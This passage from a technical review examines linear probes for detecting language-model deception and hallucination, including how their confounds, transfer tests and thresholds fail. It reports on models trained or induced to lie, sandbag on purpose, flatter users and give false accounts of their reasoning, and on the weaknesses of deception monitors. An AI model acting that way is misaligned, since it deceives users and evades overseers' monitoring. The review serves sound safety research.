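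- **Compliance.** The system prompt requires an answer in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the model's turn contains either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right one. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the brackets doesn't give the answer away.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive class.

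| Training data | Persona, original prompts | Persona, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired instructions, principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Paired instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
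| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most probes seem to work with the original prompts. With a shared prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe and one of the paired-instruction probes rank answers backwards more often than not. To test whether this happened because the model wouldn't have written the prefilled answers in that context, the researchers also put both answers under the assistant's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 and the paired-instruction probe 0.819, so prefilled text alone doesn't explain the failure.

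The last two existing recipes in the table hold up better because neither uses an instruction to separate the classes. In the "same context" data from Cundy and Gleave, a truthful and a dishonest reply follow identical prompts, so the probe has to use the reply.

Every earlier probe in the table failed the compliance test. Some reversed the ranking almost completely, so on this test the score follows the answer's format much more than its accuracy. An answer in the wrong format is also improbable, so the test doesn't separate compliance from probability. But the "Did you lie?" probe and the statement probe both scored 1.000 on the likelihood test and failed here, so probability alone doesn't explain their failures. Another probe, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on compliance, but when persona answers kept their original prompts, it ranked them mostly backwards.

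The results depend heavily on the model. On the persona-belief test, the statement probe scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4, so a recipe that avoids a confound on one model may still have it on another.

In a game designed by Jayabahu, the system prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. When the user is an ally, the true answer is also the prescribed one, so training a probe only on allies cannot separate truth from compliance. When the user is a rival, the two answers are opposites, so any score that ranks the prescribed answer with an AUROC of $A$ ranks the truth with an AUROC of $1-A$.

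Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, probes trained on allies then scored 0.006 on average on rivals, ranking the truth almost perfectly backwards. This score doesn't show that training had taught the model to hide the truth, because the information was still in the activations. Probes trained on both kinds of user, with the secret as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. These probes had about twice as many training examples, and they may have found a copy of the input, since the prompt states the secret outright.

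### Forced-opposite questions

The last row of the table shows the same remedy applied to general facts. Von Klinski and colleagues began with the affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations from the truth datasets described earlier, each prefilled as the model's reply to a request to state a fact. They added yes/no questions about chemical symbols, with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. In one example, the model is told always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled a lie. All three models put more than 99% of the probability on the obedient, false reply.

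The true statement now violates the user's instruction in a third of the training data and follows it in the rest. Truth and compliance are still correlated, but weakly enough that a logistic regression can no longer fit the data by using compliance alone.

The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are almost guaranteed, because those tests repeat a reversal it was trained on. Von Klinski and colleagues say these scores should surprise nobody. The persona-belief test has no direct counterpart in training, but several other probes also scored 1.000 on it.

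The persona results are more informative because the training data contain no characters, disputed beliefs or free-form answers. With a shared prompt, adding forced-opposite questions raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976 on Llama, from 0.668 to 0.900 on Gemma 3 and from 0.215 to 0.988 on Gemma 4. On Llama, a version that used only cities and translations did just as well, so the additional topic did not cause the gain.

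In both the persona data and the forced-opposite questions, truth goes against the instruction. The improvement shows that the repair carries over to new content and a milder kind of instruction, but it is little evidence about confounds that neither dataset reverses. On Llama, moving the original truth probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn also raised its score from 0.607 to 0.898, a larger gain than the forced-opposite questions produced.

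Fictional personas were the hardest. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model's training text describes fictional worlds so thoroughly that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

The results also suggest confounds that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests, and 1.000 on personas with their original prompts, but only 0.171 with a shared prompt. Likelihood, persona belief and compliance, at least as these tests measure them, can't account for the drop. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character, though the study did not test this. For example, an astronomer persona who believes the Sun circles the Earth would regard the correct statement as the lie.

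### Whether the persona is lying

If that is right, the probe may not have made a mistake. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie relative to what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to deceive. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a falsehood misinforms the user whether or not the model was playing a part. If a lie is instead defined relative to the persona's beliefs, a model that fully adopts the astronomer's view is sincere when it says that the Sun circles the Earth, and the probe's score of 0.171 becomes 0.829. Cooney and colleagues raise the concern that role-play may be sincere in their own data, so they treat their role-play data mainly as a way to compare detectors.

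In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models adopt a persona's beliefs. They gave models historical personas such as Darwin and used a truth probe to score claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on the scores. Even fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters moved the scores only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. When the user replied that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned models stood by such claims 14% of the time.

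Training on a narrow set of harmful answers can change a model more deeply, making it broadly misaligned. In a Llama model trained this way, false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from false towards true, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

These results support the view that a prompted persona's falsehoods contradict what the model represents as true. But half of the evidence comes from a truth probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also placed the claims in the user's turn, so the probe scored statements the model was reading, though they report that moving the claims to the model's own turn did not change the results much. The challenge test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe, but a model might also back down out of politeness.

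### Thirty-six ways to frame one contrast

Even when researchers agree on the concept, they have to choose how to word the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026), Noël measured how much that choice matters for evaluation awareness, a model's representation of whether someone is testing it. The usual probe is the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text in every pair.

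Noël then scored each direction on 400 separate prompts using the field's common measure, the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Researchers have correlated such scores with model size to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The table shows three pairs with the same test framing, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors.

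| Framing of ordinary use | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| An agent in the middle of a task for a user | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | −0.82 |

A given pair produces much the same trend on new prompts, even though correlations over four models are normally too noisy to interpret. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half, the 36 pairs' trends on one half correlated at 0.78 with their trends on the other. The sign of the trend also varied in two other series of models, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends with model size, and both results fall within the range Noël obtained by changing the framing.

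The directions themselves explain why. Two directions built from the same pair of framings with different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A direction from test framing $i$ and ordinary framing $j$ behaves roughly like a sum,

$$d_{ij} = c + e_i + f_j$$

where $c$ is common to all the pairs, and $e_i$ and $f_j$ are specific to the two framings. Noël estimates that these parts account for 27%, 40% and 32% of the squared length. If the parts are perpendicular, two directions with no framing in common should have a cosine of about 0.27, and two that share a framing about 0.6 to 0.7. The average over all the combinations is 0.37, as Noël observed.

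More tasks can't remove $e_i$ and $f_j$, because every task in a class has the same framing. A single task already gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the one from the full set. If $e_i$ and $f_j$ are unrelated across framings, averaging six pairs that have no framing in common divides their contribution to the squared length by six, which raises the common share from 27% to about 70%.

Comparisons between models follow the same logic. Noël uses a coefficient from measurement theory that is 1 when a score reflects only lasting differences between models and 0 when it reflects none. For $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ samples of test items, it is

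$$\frac{M}{M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn)}$$

Here $M$ is the variance between models after averaging over framings and items. $F$ measures how much the order of the models changes across framings, $I$ measures how much it changes across items, and $R$ is the remainder. On the Qwen2.5 models, differences between models made up only 0.8% of the total variance in scores, and $F$ was 13.4 times $I$.

Adding items shrinks only the terms divided by $n$. With one pair of framings, unlimited items would raise the coefficient from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited framings with the original items would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that, if models differ as much as published scores imply, reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 takes about nine pairs of framings.

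The 0.8% figure is specific to those four models. In the other two series the share was between 2% and 13%, though changing the framing still reordered the models more than changing the items did. The 400 scoring prompts are also confounded, because one class consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Some of the variation between framings may therefore come from how well each direction detects the multiple-choice format.

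Deception probes are similarly sensitive to wording. When Natarajan and colleagues tested theirs on one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the default pair scored 0.374 and a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697. They chose the better pair using results on that benchmark, so 0.697 is an upper estimate.

Retraining a probe for each new prompt can make the model appear to change when it hasn't. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the order to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B and trained a new probe on allies for each version. The AUROCs of these probes on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a separate reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 versions. For the version where the retrained probe scored 0.080, both probes were 100% accurate on allies, so the usual validation gave no reason to prefer either.

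More varied prompts don't always produce a better detector. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the standard paired instructions with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training data, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. This may be because averaging removes only what is specific to each instruction, and every pair still has an instruction to deceive in one class but not the other.

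## Text the model wrote versus text written elsewhere

Many of the deception probes in the previous section were trained on responses that someone else had written and placed in the model's turn. In deployment, a probe monitors responses that the model writes itself. If the model processes the two kinds of text differently, a probe can learn to detect who wrote a response instead of whether it is deceptive.

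### What changes with the author

An activation depends only on the model and the tokens so far. If researchers save a model's response and later run it through the same model after the same prompt, they recover the activations from when the model wrote it. If they put the response after a different prompt, even the model's own text can behave like off-policy text, because the activations change and the model might never have written those words there.

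Models usually assign lower probability to off-policy text than to their own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one token. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. In a wider comparison, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of around 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models of around 2 billion.

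Activations also differ between text the model wrote and text written elsewhere. G. and Lindsey found the directions along which a Llama model's activations track surprise and uncertainty. When they replaced the model's own turns in a conversation with turns from a small Qwen model, the new directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones, even though the same Llama model read the text in the same chat format.

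A prefill can also conflict with what the model was about to write. When asked to think of a food, a chat model has often chosen one before it writes its first word. When G. and Lindsey began the answer with "Haggis is", entropy over the rest of the response rose. The model could also report that its answer had been prefilled. It stopped reporting this when they swapped the information it had stored while reading the question for information from a question about haggis. Similarly, a scripted lie may follow a prompt that was leading the model towards an honest answer, and a probe could learn to detect this mismatch.

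Style also reveals who wrote a text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained linear probes to separate a model's one- or two-sentence news summaries from the BBC's. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC was above 0.99 whether or not the model saw the article. A score based on the summary's probability did equally well with the article but reached only 0.48 without it, so low probability can't be the only cue. Vocabulary might be enough to separate the summaries, which is why *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its authorship probes with text-only baselines. Style and low probability can each mislead a deception probe.

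Some chat models also represent whether they wrote a text, and this representation affects their answers. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes a direction in the model's activations. Adding it made the model claim to have written any text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship.

### When the author matches the label

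A researcher may build a training set from honest answers sampled from the model and scripted lies, because both are easy to produce. The table shows the results for a probe that detects only whether the model wrote the text.

| Honest answers | Dishonest answers | Accuracy from author alone | What can still go with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Scripted | 100% | Style and probability |
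| Scripted | Scripted | 50% | Probability, if the model finds one answer likelier |
| Sampled | Sampled | 50% | Whatever led the model to lie |

The two-feature model from earlier shows the problem with the first design. Suppose honesty moves the activations by $a = 1$ and authorship moves them by $b = 2$, with noise of variance 1. Authorship matches the label perfectly, so a difference-of-means probe reaches an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out examples and detects 99% of the lies at a threshold of 0.

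When the probe is in use, the model writes everything, so authorship adds the same 4 points to every score. Honest answers still score higher on average, at 5 compared with 3 for lies, both with a standard deviation of about 2.2. AUROC falls to 0.74 because the probe's weight on authorship now adds noise without helping to separate honest answers from lies. The old threshold catches only 9% of the lies.

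Scripting both classes, as in the shared-persona prefill, prevents a probe from separating them by whether the model wrote the text, but it can leave one class more probable under the model than the other. Sampling both classes from the model makes the prompt a confound instead, because a model that answers honestly by default has to be prompted differently to produce lies.

### Spontaneous and instructed lies

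*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write all the responses and varied the reason for lying. Each system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, which the user then asked about. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to leave something out. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a judge model then labeled whether each response was deceptive.

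| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies did almost as well on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies transferred less well to spontaneous ones. The best result in that direction, shown in the last row, came from probes trained at the end of the prompt and applied to the response. The model has not yet said anything at the end of the prompt, so these probes can only have learned from the effect of the instruction. They still caught most spontaneous lies, which suggests that the two settings share something. The deception directions from responses in the two settings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

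The asymmetry was much larger when probes were used to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

Luikham suggests two explanations. Spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds obvious ones, or the judge's noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. A simpler explanation is that the instructed data let a probe detect the instruction, while the spontaneous data contain no instruction. The spontaneous prompts also revealed little about whether the model would go on to lie, since a probe at the end of them reached an AUROC of only 0.60.

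The study covers only one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios. Its results support collecting spontaneous lies where possible. They don't show how much it matters who wrote the text, because the tested model wrote every response.

### Natural and inserted errors

Research on hallucinations has compared a model's own errors with artificial ones more directly. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) notes that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate. Researchers therefore often insert errors into correct text, which gives them exact labels.

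CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) compared a model's own errors with artificial ones in an early paper, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* They had Llama-2-13B summarise news, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked whatever the source didn't support. The artificial errors for the news task came from summaries that people had edited to be wrong. For the other two tasks, they kept a reference response and changed the source so that the two no longer matched.

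The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a probe finds with the share of the cases it flags that are really errors. A probe that guesses gets a high F1 score when errors are common.

| Task | Inserted to inserted | Natural to natural | Inserted to natural | Guessing on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
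| Restaurants | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On restaurant descriptions, a probe that was nearly perfect on inserted errors did no better than guessing on natural ones. The news comparison is less fair because the artificial training set was smaller, but the training sets matched in size for the other two tasks.

Inserted errors differ from natural ones in both who wrote them and what kind of error they are, so the table doesn't show which difference matters. In another experiment, which helps to separate the two, CH-Wang and colleagues ran the 13-billion-parameter model's responses through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions and trained probes on those activations. They found no significant difference in probe performance, even though the models reading the text hadn't written it.

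Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found the same across model families. They had Claude check the names, dates and citations in long responses by searching the web. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B lost at most 0.02 of AUROC when its training responses came from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral. AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower when probes scored responses written by a different model from the one whose activations they read. The probes in this second test included small trainable adapters inside the model, so plain linear probes may transfer less well.

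Together, these results suggest that the kind of error matters more than which model wrote it, at least for hallucinations.

Inserted errors can sometimes be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) took detectors trained on errors inserted into peer reviews and tested them on 1,161 real reviews containing 20 genuine errors. The best detector found all 20 but also raised about 250 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 22%. These detectors were language models fine-tuned to read text, so the result is only weak evidence about probes, which read activations.

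Natural errors do not guarantee transfer either. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that both linear probes and more elaborate detectors perform near randomly outside their training distribution. Its evaluations include RAGTruth, a collection of errors that models made on their own.

### Whether on-policy lies solve the problem

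If off-policy training data were the main reason lie detectors fail, they should work when trained on a model's own lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by eliciting on-policy lies in 12 settings. Depending on the setting, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere, deliberately underperformed, agreed with a mistaken user or gave a false account of their reasoning. The dataset has about 200,000 examples from eight model families.

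Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned Gemma-3 models as detectors instead of probes. The models read a transcript and answered whether it contained a lie. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On types left out of training, AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Combining more datasets did not help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

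How well a probe transferred depended on the surface similarity between the training and test cases. Training on cases where a model denied being able to make ASCII art helped with cases where it played chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claimed inability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, example questions taught the model to choose whichever option had a star, and it later justified a starred wrong answer without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the model can't report it.
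- Some of the lies may be reflexes. An unsure model might change its answer because of how the user framed the question, without any plan to mislead.
- The context may change what the model believes, as may happen with the personas in the previous section. The detector then learns to spot the role.

The first explanation applies less to probes than to these detectors, because a probe can read activations from when the model produced its answer. The other two explanations concern the labels, so they apply equally to a probe trained on the same data.

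The prompts are another likely cause. In the chess setting, the honest example's system prompt describes the model as a strong player, while the dishonest example's prompt includes a threat to delete the model's weights if its rating gets too high. A detector with access to the system prompt can learn to detect the threat, which works only for that type of lie.

The study shows that on-policy data alone are not enough, but we can't tell whether they helped because it did not include matching detectors trained on scripted lies.

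### Labelling a lie that nobody scripted

Whoever writes a scripted falsehood knows that it is false. A falsehood that a model produces unprompted could be a mistake, so researchers also have to establish that the model believed otherwise. Hopkins and colleagues first asked each question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels. It changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a statement differently when told that it wrote the statement.

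A changed answer is weak evidence of sycophancy because models' answers vary anyway. Adding a user's opinion to a question sometimes flips the answer at random, towards the user's view or away from it, but the original labels counted every flip towards the user's view as sycophancy.

Systematic labelling errors can explain why the detectors failed on new types of lie, because they train a detector to track the wrong property, such as agreement with the user. Random errors would have lowered the score on familiar types too, so they can't explain the failure.

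Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive, to see how well researchers had verified the models' beliefs. They found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green, for example, might now believe it, or might have learned to say it automatically.

For their own models, they discarded responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected behaviour in new situations. For example, they asked a model that was hiding its knowledge of the user's gender to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief in 78% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. An earlier model, trained to treat the user as female, assumed a male user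 23% of the time.

Asking the model directly is less reliable. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B whether it had a hidden objective, it answered "yes", though nobody had trained it to have one.

This kind of verification is circular, as they point out. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already lie detection, so a test set can include only lies that some method can detect. Their selection favoured lies that show up in written reasoning, and a judge that reads the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

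Cooney and colleagues also checked labels from Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors. One part consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, where a wrong answer under a harmful framing counts as a lie. An automated reviewer disputed the answer marked correct in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If a third of the supposed lies weren't lies and all the honest labels were right, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.83.

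### When on-policy examples are scarce

For hallucination probes, another model's natural errors are a good substitute for the probed model's own, because whether a citation exists doesn't depend on who wrote it. Obeso and colleagues found that training on another model's labelled responses reduced performance very little. Another model's lies are a riskier choice, because a lie depends on what its author believed, and the probed model may treat the same sentence as true.

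Another option is to create conditions in which the model itself makes more errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call such data semi-natural. In one dataset they describe, the model has to answer questions without the passage that contains the answers. The errors are real, but those caused by missing information are overrepresented. Luikham similarly gives the model incentives to deceive so that it produces more lies itself.

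If scripted text is the only option for training, both classes should be scripted, and the model should assign them about equal probability. The few on-policy examples are probably more useful for testing the probe and setting its threshold than for training it. With 50 lies and 50 honest responses, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a working probe from guessing, but not to choose between two good probes.

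## Measuring transfer with a matrix of held-out datasets

A probe's score on one new dataset can be misleadingly high if that dataset shares the training data's confound, or misleadingly low if it reverses the confound. Researchers therefore test probes on several datasets and arrange the scores in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset.

### Building the matrix

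1. Choose datasets about the same concept that differ in known ways, such as topic, format or who wrote the responses. Each needs examples of both classes.
2. Split each dataset into a training part and a test part, and train one probe on each training part by the same method.
3. Score every probe on every test part. The diagonal then holds the in-distribution scores.
4. Add a row in which the probe for each column trains on all the datasets except the one in that column. This is leave-one-dataset-out testing.

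A matrix tests only what varies between its datasets, so we have to know how they differ. *Rift* (2026) reports a matrix for lies about three subjects in a small Qwen model, and all six transfers between subjects have an AUROC of 1.000. But every subject uses the same template for honest and dishonest examples, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The scores show that the probe transfers across these three subjects, but not that it detects deception.

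The leave-one-out row is a stricter test than the one Ying and colleagues used, because they trained their joint probe on every dataset involved.

Fomin ran the leave-one-out test on malicious prompts with four models, and AUROC was 0.08 to 0.165 lower than with random splits. The result depends on whether a dataset similar to the tested one remains in the training data. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, averaged 71% with one left out at a time and 45% with both left out.

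### A worked example

Return to the two-feature model, in which truth moves the activations by 1 unit and sentence length by 2, with noise of variance 1. Suppose a researcher has three equally large datasets. Length is unrelated to truth in the first, true statements are short and false ones long in the second, and the third has the opposite pattern. Difference-of-means probes with unlimited data then have these AUROCs:

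| Trained on | Balanced | Short truths | Long truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Short truths | 0.63 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| Long truths | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| The other two datasets | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The probe trained on the balanced dataset has the lowest score on the diagonal, but it is the only one that works on every dataset. Mallen and colleagues similarly found that supervised probes' in-distribution scores poorly predicted how well the probes transferred.

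The probe trained on balanced data scores 0.92 on short truths, but the probe trained on short truths scores only 0.63 on balanced data. The first probe uses only truth, which predicts the label in both datasets. The second also uses length, which doesn't predict the label in the balanced data. In a real matrix, an asymmetry like this suggests that one dataset contains a cue the other lacks, though noisy labels or a small training set can produce the same pattern.

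An AUROC of 0.03 is far from chance, so the probe must be detecting something that predicts the label in both datasets, but in opposite directions. Flipping the sign of the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.97. The researcher would need labels from the new dataset to know to flip them, though a few would be enough because the reversal is so strong. Flipping the probe permanently would lower its AUROC on balanced data from 0.63 to 0.37.

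Choosing the better sign separately for each cell would also guarantee scores of at least 0.5, even for a random direction. Some label-free methods leave the sign undetermined. In their main transfer tests, Mallen and colleagues set it with labels from the training distribution.

The last row shows that adding data can help or hurt. The length cues in the two confounded datasets cancel out, so a probe trained on both is as good as one trained on the balanced data. But adding the long truths to the balanced data lowers the score on short truths from 0.92 to 0.16.

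### Thresholds and ceilings

A monitor needs a threshold that works on new data, as well as a good ranking. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) left out each of 29 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts in turn and kept the threshold at a predicted probability of 0.5. They argue that tuning the threshold on each new dataset would test the probe and the tuning together. At the fixed threshold, their linear probe labelled 99.6% of one collection of harmless tool-use conversations as malicious. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

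A threshold can also come from ordinary traffic, which requires no examples of deception from the new setting. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* sets the threshold so that at most 1% of neutral chat messages trigger a false alarm, then measures the share of deceptive responses the probe catches.

Only 7 of David and colleagues' 29 datasets contain both classes, so AUROC can't be computed separately for the other 22. For those 7, the researchers report the average of the separate AUROCs and a pooled AUROC, which also compares positive examples from one dataset with negative examples from another. A small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.844 but a pooled AUROC of 0.747. It ranked examples fairly well within each dataset, but its scores weren't comparable between datasets.

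Some datasets are harder than others, so researchers often compare a transferred probe with one trained on the test dataset itself. Dividing one AUROC by the other is misleading because guessing already scores 0.5. A better measure is

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - 0.5}$$

where the ceiling is the diagonal score in the same column. In the worked example, the short-truths probe recovers about 30% of the available performance on balanced data. But the balanced probe recovers only 84% on short truths, even though it makes the best possible use of truth, because the ceiling probe also exploits length. A confounded test dataset therefore makes a good probe look worse than it is.

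### Keeping test data out of the choices

Researchers can raise off-diagonal scores without improving the probe if they choose its settings by looking at the test data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a study of image classifiers, describes two ways to avoid this. Researchers can choose the settings using held-out examples from the training datasets, or they can leave out each training dataset in turn and keep the settings that transfer best to the omitted datasets. The paper excludes choosing settings on the test dataset from valid benchmarking methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several datasets at once, because it is harder to fit one choice of settings to all of them.

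A probe's main settings are the layer and token it reads. On the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe detected 43% of HarmBench prompts when it read the end of the user's message and 65% when it read the end of the whole prompt. On LLMail, a set of malicious emails, the same change lowered detection from 71% to 29%. Picking the better token for each dataset would give 65% and 71%, but no single probe achieved both.

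Researchers usually standardise activations before training by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports transfer scores using the training data's statistics, which are all that a deployed auditor has, and also using the test set's. For a linear probe, changing the averages shifts every output equally and leaves AUROC unchanged. Changing the standard deviations reweights the dimensions, which can change how the probe ranks the examples.

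Scores on the diagonal can also be inflated if tokens from one dialogue, or statements about one city, appear in both the training and test parts, because the probe can score well by recognising the dialogue or city. Researchers should therefore split the data by dialogue or topic. Small test sets also make scores unstable. In the five-model test described below, a single split left only about 17 honest dialogues for validation, and AUROC varied from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. Five-fold cross-validation, with each dialogue kept within one fold, then replaced the single split.

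Resampling the examples in a test set measures the uncertainty in one cell of the matrix, but not how much accuracy might differ on another dataset. In David and colleagues' leave-one-out tests, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across datasets, compared with at most 0.01 across random splits. An average over 29 datasets therefore has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the difference between the best and worst of their five probe types. Comparing probe types on the same datasets is more precise, but the ranking changed from one dataset to the next.

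### A survey of truth probes

In 2024, an early survey combined eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers to train about 1,500 truth probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, and tested each probe on every dataset. For most datasets, a probe had to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. The author divided each probe's accuracy on a dataset by the best accuracy that any method achieved by training on that same dataset.

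From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of that accuracy. The best was a difference-of-means probe, which recovered 92.8% on average. The author chose it using validation data and, to be fair, compared each pair of probes only on datasets that neither was trained on.

The 80% threshold is lower than it sounds because it is relative to the best accuracy on each dataset. If the best accuracy is 90%, a probe passes with 72%, and guessing, at 50%, already reaches 56% of the best. The datasets came from three earlier papers, and grouping them by how well probes transferred between them roughly matched grouping them by paper. Some of the transfer therefore probably depends on shared formats.

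### Deception probes on five small models

A test published in August 2026 found much weaker transfer for deception. It used three datasets released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which cover role-play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging. For each of five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the test used logistic regression probes trained on activations averaged over the tokens of each response. Mean AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 transfers to another dataset, the mean was 0.468.

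That average includes one consistent reversal, in which probes trained on role-play scored below chance on sandbagging in all five models (0.157 to 0.273, with standard errors of at most 0.016). The other 25 cells average about 0.52, which is still close to guessing.

The role-play data are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may explain the reversal. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 even on the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that they relied on an easy cue. In addition, Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, and its lies may not have contradicted what the smaller models knew.

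The 30 transfers are also not fully independent, because they are six dataset pairs repeated on five models with the same text. They don't contradict the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the 70-billion-parameter model. The author reproduced those AUROCs exactly from the released scores.

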